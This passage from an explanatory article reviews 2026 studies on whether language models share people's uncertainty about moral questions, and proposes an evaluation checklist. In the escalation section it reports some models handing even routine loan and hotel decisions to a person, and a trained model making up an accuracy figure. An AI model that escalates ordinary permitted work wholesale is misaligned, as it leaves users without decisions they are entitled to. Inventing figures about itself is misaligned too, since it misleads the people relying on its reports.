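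How a developer asks for the uncertainty also matters. Ni and colleagues found that asking a model what share of people would choose an answer nearly always gave a better VarCorr than asking ten times for the most likely answer and counting the responses. Repeated runs can still help a developer spot unstable verdicts, even on questions people find easy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that verdicts which varied between identical runs were more likely to flip after small changes to the scenario.

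### Agreement for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority label on 88% to 89% of them. The annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

The annotators and models often gave different reasons for their judgments. In one question, a driver who is supposed to pay a toll gives the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the questions about excuses, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%).

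A model that focuses on the theft may be unsure about different cases than a person who focuses on the toll. However, people also gave different reasons from one another. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the moral principles that people and models chose for the excuses overlapped by 0.235, while those that different annotators chose overlapped by 0.265. There were only five annotators, with broadly Central European backgrounds.

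The study scored models against majority labels, so they couldn't get credit for being appropriately unsure. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) includes the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compares models with people's quick and considered votes, but it too measures agreement rather than uncertainty. There is still little evidence on whether the newest models are unsure about the same moral questions as people.

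### Handing the decision to a person

A model that won't choose at random may still pass the decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) had six models predict which group a person would save in a Moral Machine dilemma, then choose whether to act on that prediction or escalate the decision to a person. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time.

Llama 3.3 70B rarely flipped a coin in the kidney study but escalated nearly every Moral Machine dilemma. The studies used different dilemmas and offered different options, and leaving a life to chance isn't the same as asking someone to take responsibility. A low rate of coin flips therefore doesn't prove that a model would act without supervision.

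DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret the high escalation rates as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer, but general caution is a better explanation for some models. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B also tended to escalate ordinary decisions about loans and hotel bookings, even when the prompt included a highly accurate prediction. If a model escalates everything, its escalations don't show which dilemmas are close.

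Whether escalation is sensible depends on what mistakes cost. In the paper's rule, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a person's review / cost of an error).

If one error is as bad as four reviews, a case should go to review when the model has less than a 75% chance of being correct. No model predicted more than about 71% of the Moral Machine choices correctly, so at that threshold it would be reasonable to escalate nearly all of them.

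The researchers also trained a small model to apply this rule to ordinary decisions. It made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. When the prompt didn't, the model made up an accuracy figure, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. Training can teach a model to act cautiously, but the model still needs a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty.

### What a good result would be

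A developer might want a model to copy people's hesitation, to report it or to act cautiously. Each aim calls for different behaviour on a close kidney question. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) makes a related distinction between acting conservatively, deferring to human experts and admitting uncertainty.

| Aim | What the model does | How to test it |
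|---|---|---|
| Copy hesitation | Flips a coin as often as people do on that pair | Compare its answers with held-out human answers, question by question |
| Report hesitation | States how people divide and how sure they are | Compare the stated figures with held-out votes and certainty ratings |
| Act cautiously | Passes the decision to a doctor or an ethics committee | Add up the costs of its errors and its unnecessary referrals |

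Copying is useful for simulating a survey, but a hospital wouldn't want software to allocate a kidney by coin flip just because a third of the public would. Reporting suits a chatbot that gives moral advice, and it doesn't require the chatbot's own answers to vary. Cautious action depends on what could go wrong as well as how people feel, so a model should sometimes stop and ask even when most people would be confident, for example when an important medical fact is missing.

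*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) treats evenly split verdicts as a fault. Its decisiveness score is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), where p is how often the model gives a particular verdict. The score is 1 for complete consistency, 0.64 for a 90 to 10 split and 0 for an even split, so a model that perfectly copied an evenly divided public would score 0. The paper's reason is that nobody can predict a choice made this way or explain it on moral grounds. This is a good objection to models that make moral decisions at random, but not to models that report doubt. A model could consistently refer the kidney question to a committee and say that people are split over it.

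### An acceptance checklist

A developer should set the pass marks before seeing the results. For a model that is meant to copy or report people's doubt, the requirements could be:

1. Several people answered each test question, some of them twice, and the model saw none of those answers in training.
2. The model's probabilities match the frequencies of individual answers, on contested questions as well as easy ones.
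3. Its VarCorr is close to the correlation between two random halves of the annotators.
4. Its DistAlign is better than that of a model that predicts the same split for every question.
5. It predicts how often people change their answers to repeated questions.
6. It does better on VarCorr and on repeats than models trained on shuffled hesitation.
7. Its doubt stays about the same when only the wording changes, and shifts as people's does when morally relevant facts change.
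8. It remains confident on questions that rested, well-informed people find clear, such as whether to help someone trick a grandparent with dementia out of a house.

A model that makes decisions should also have a lower total loss than both a model that always acts and one that always asks a person.
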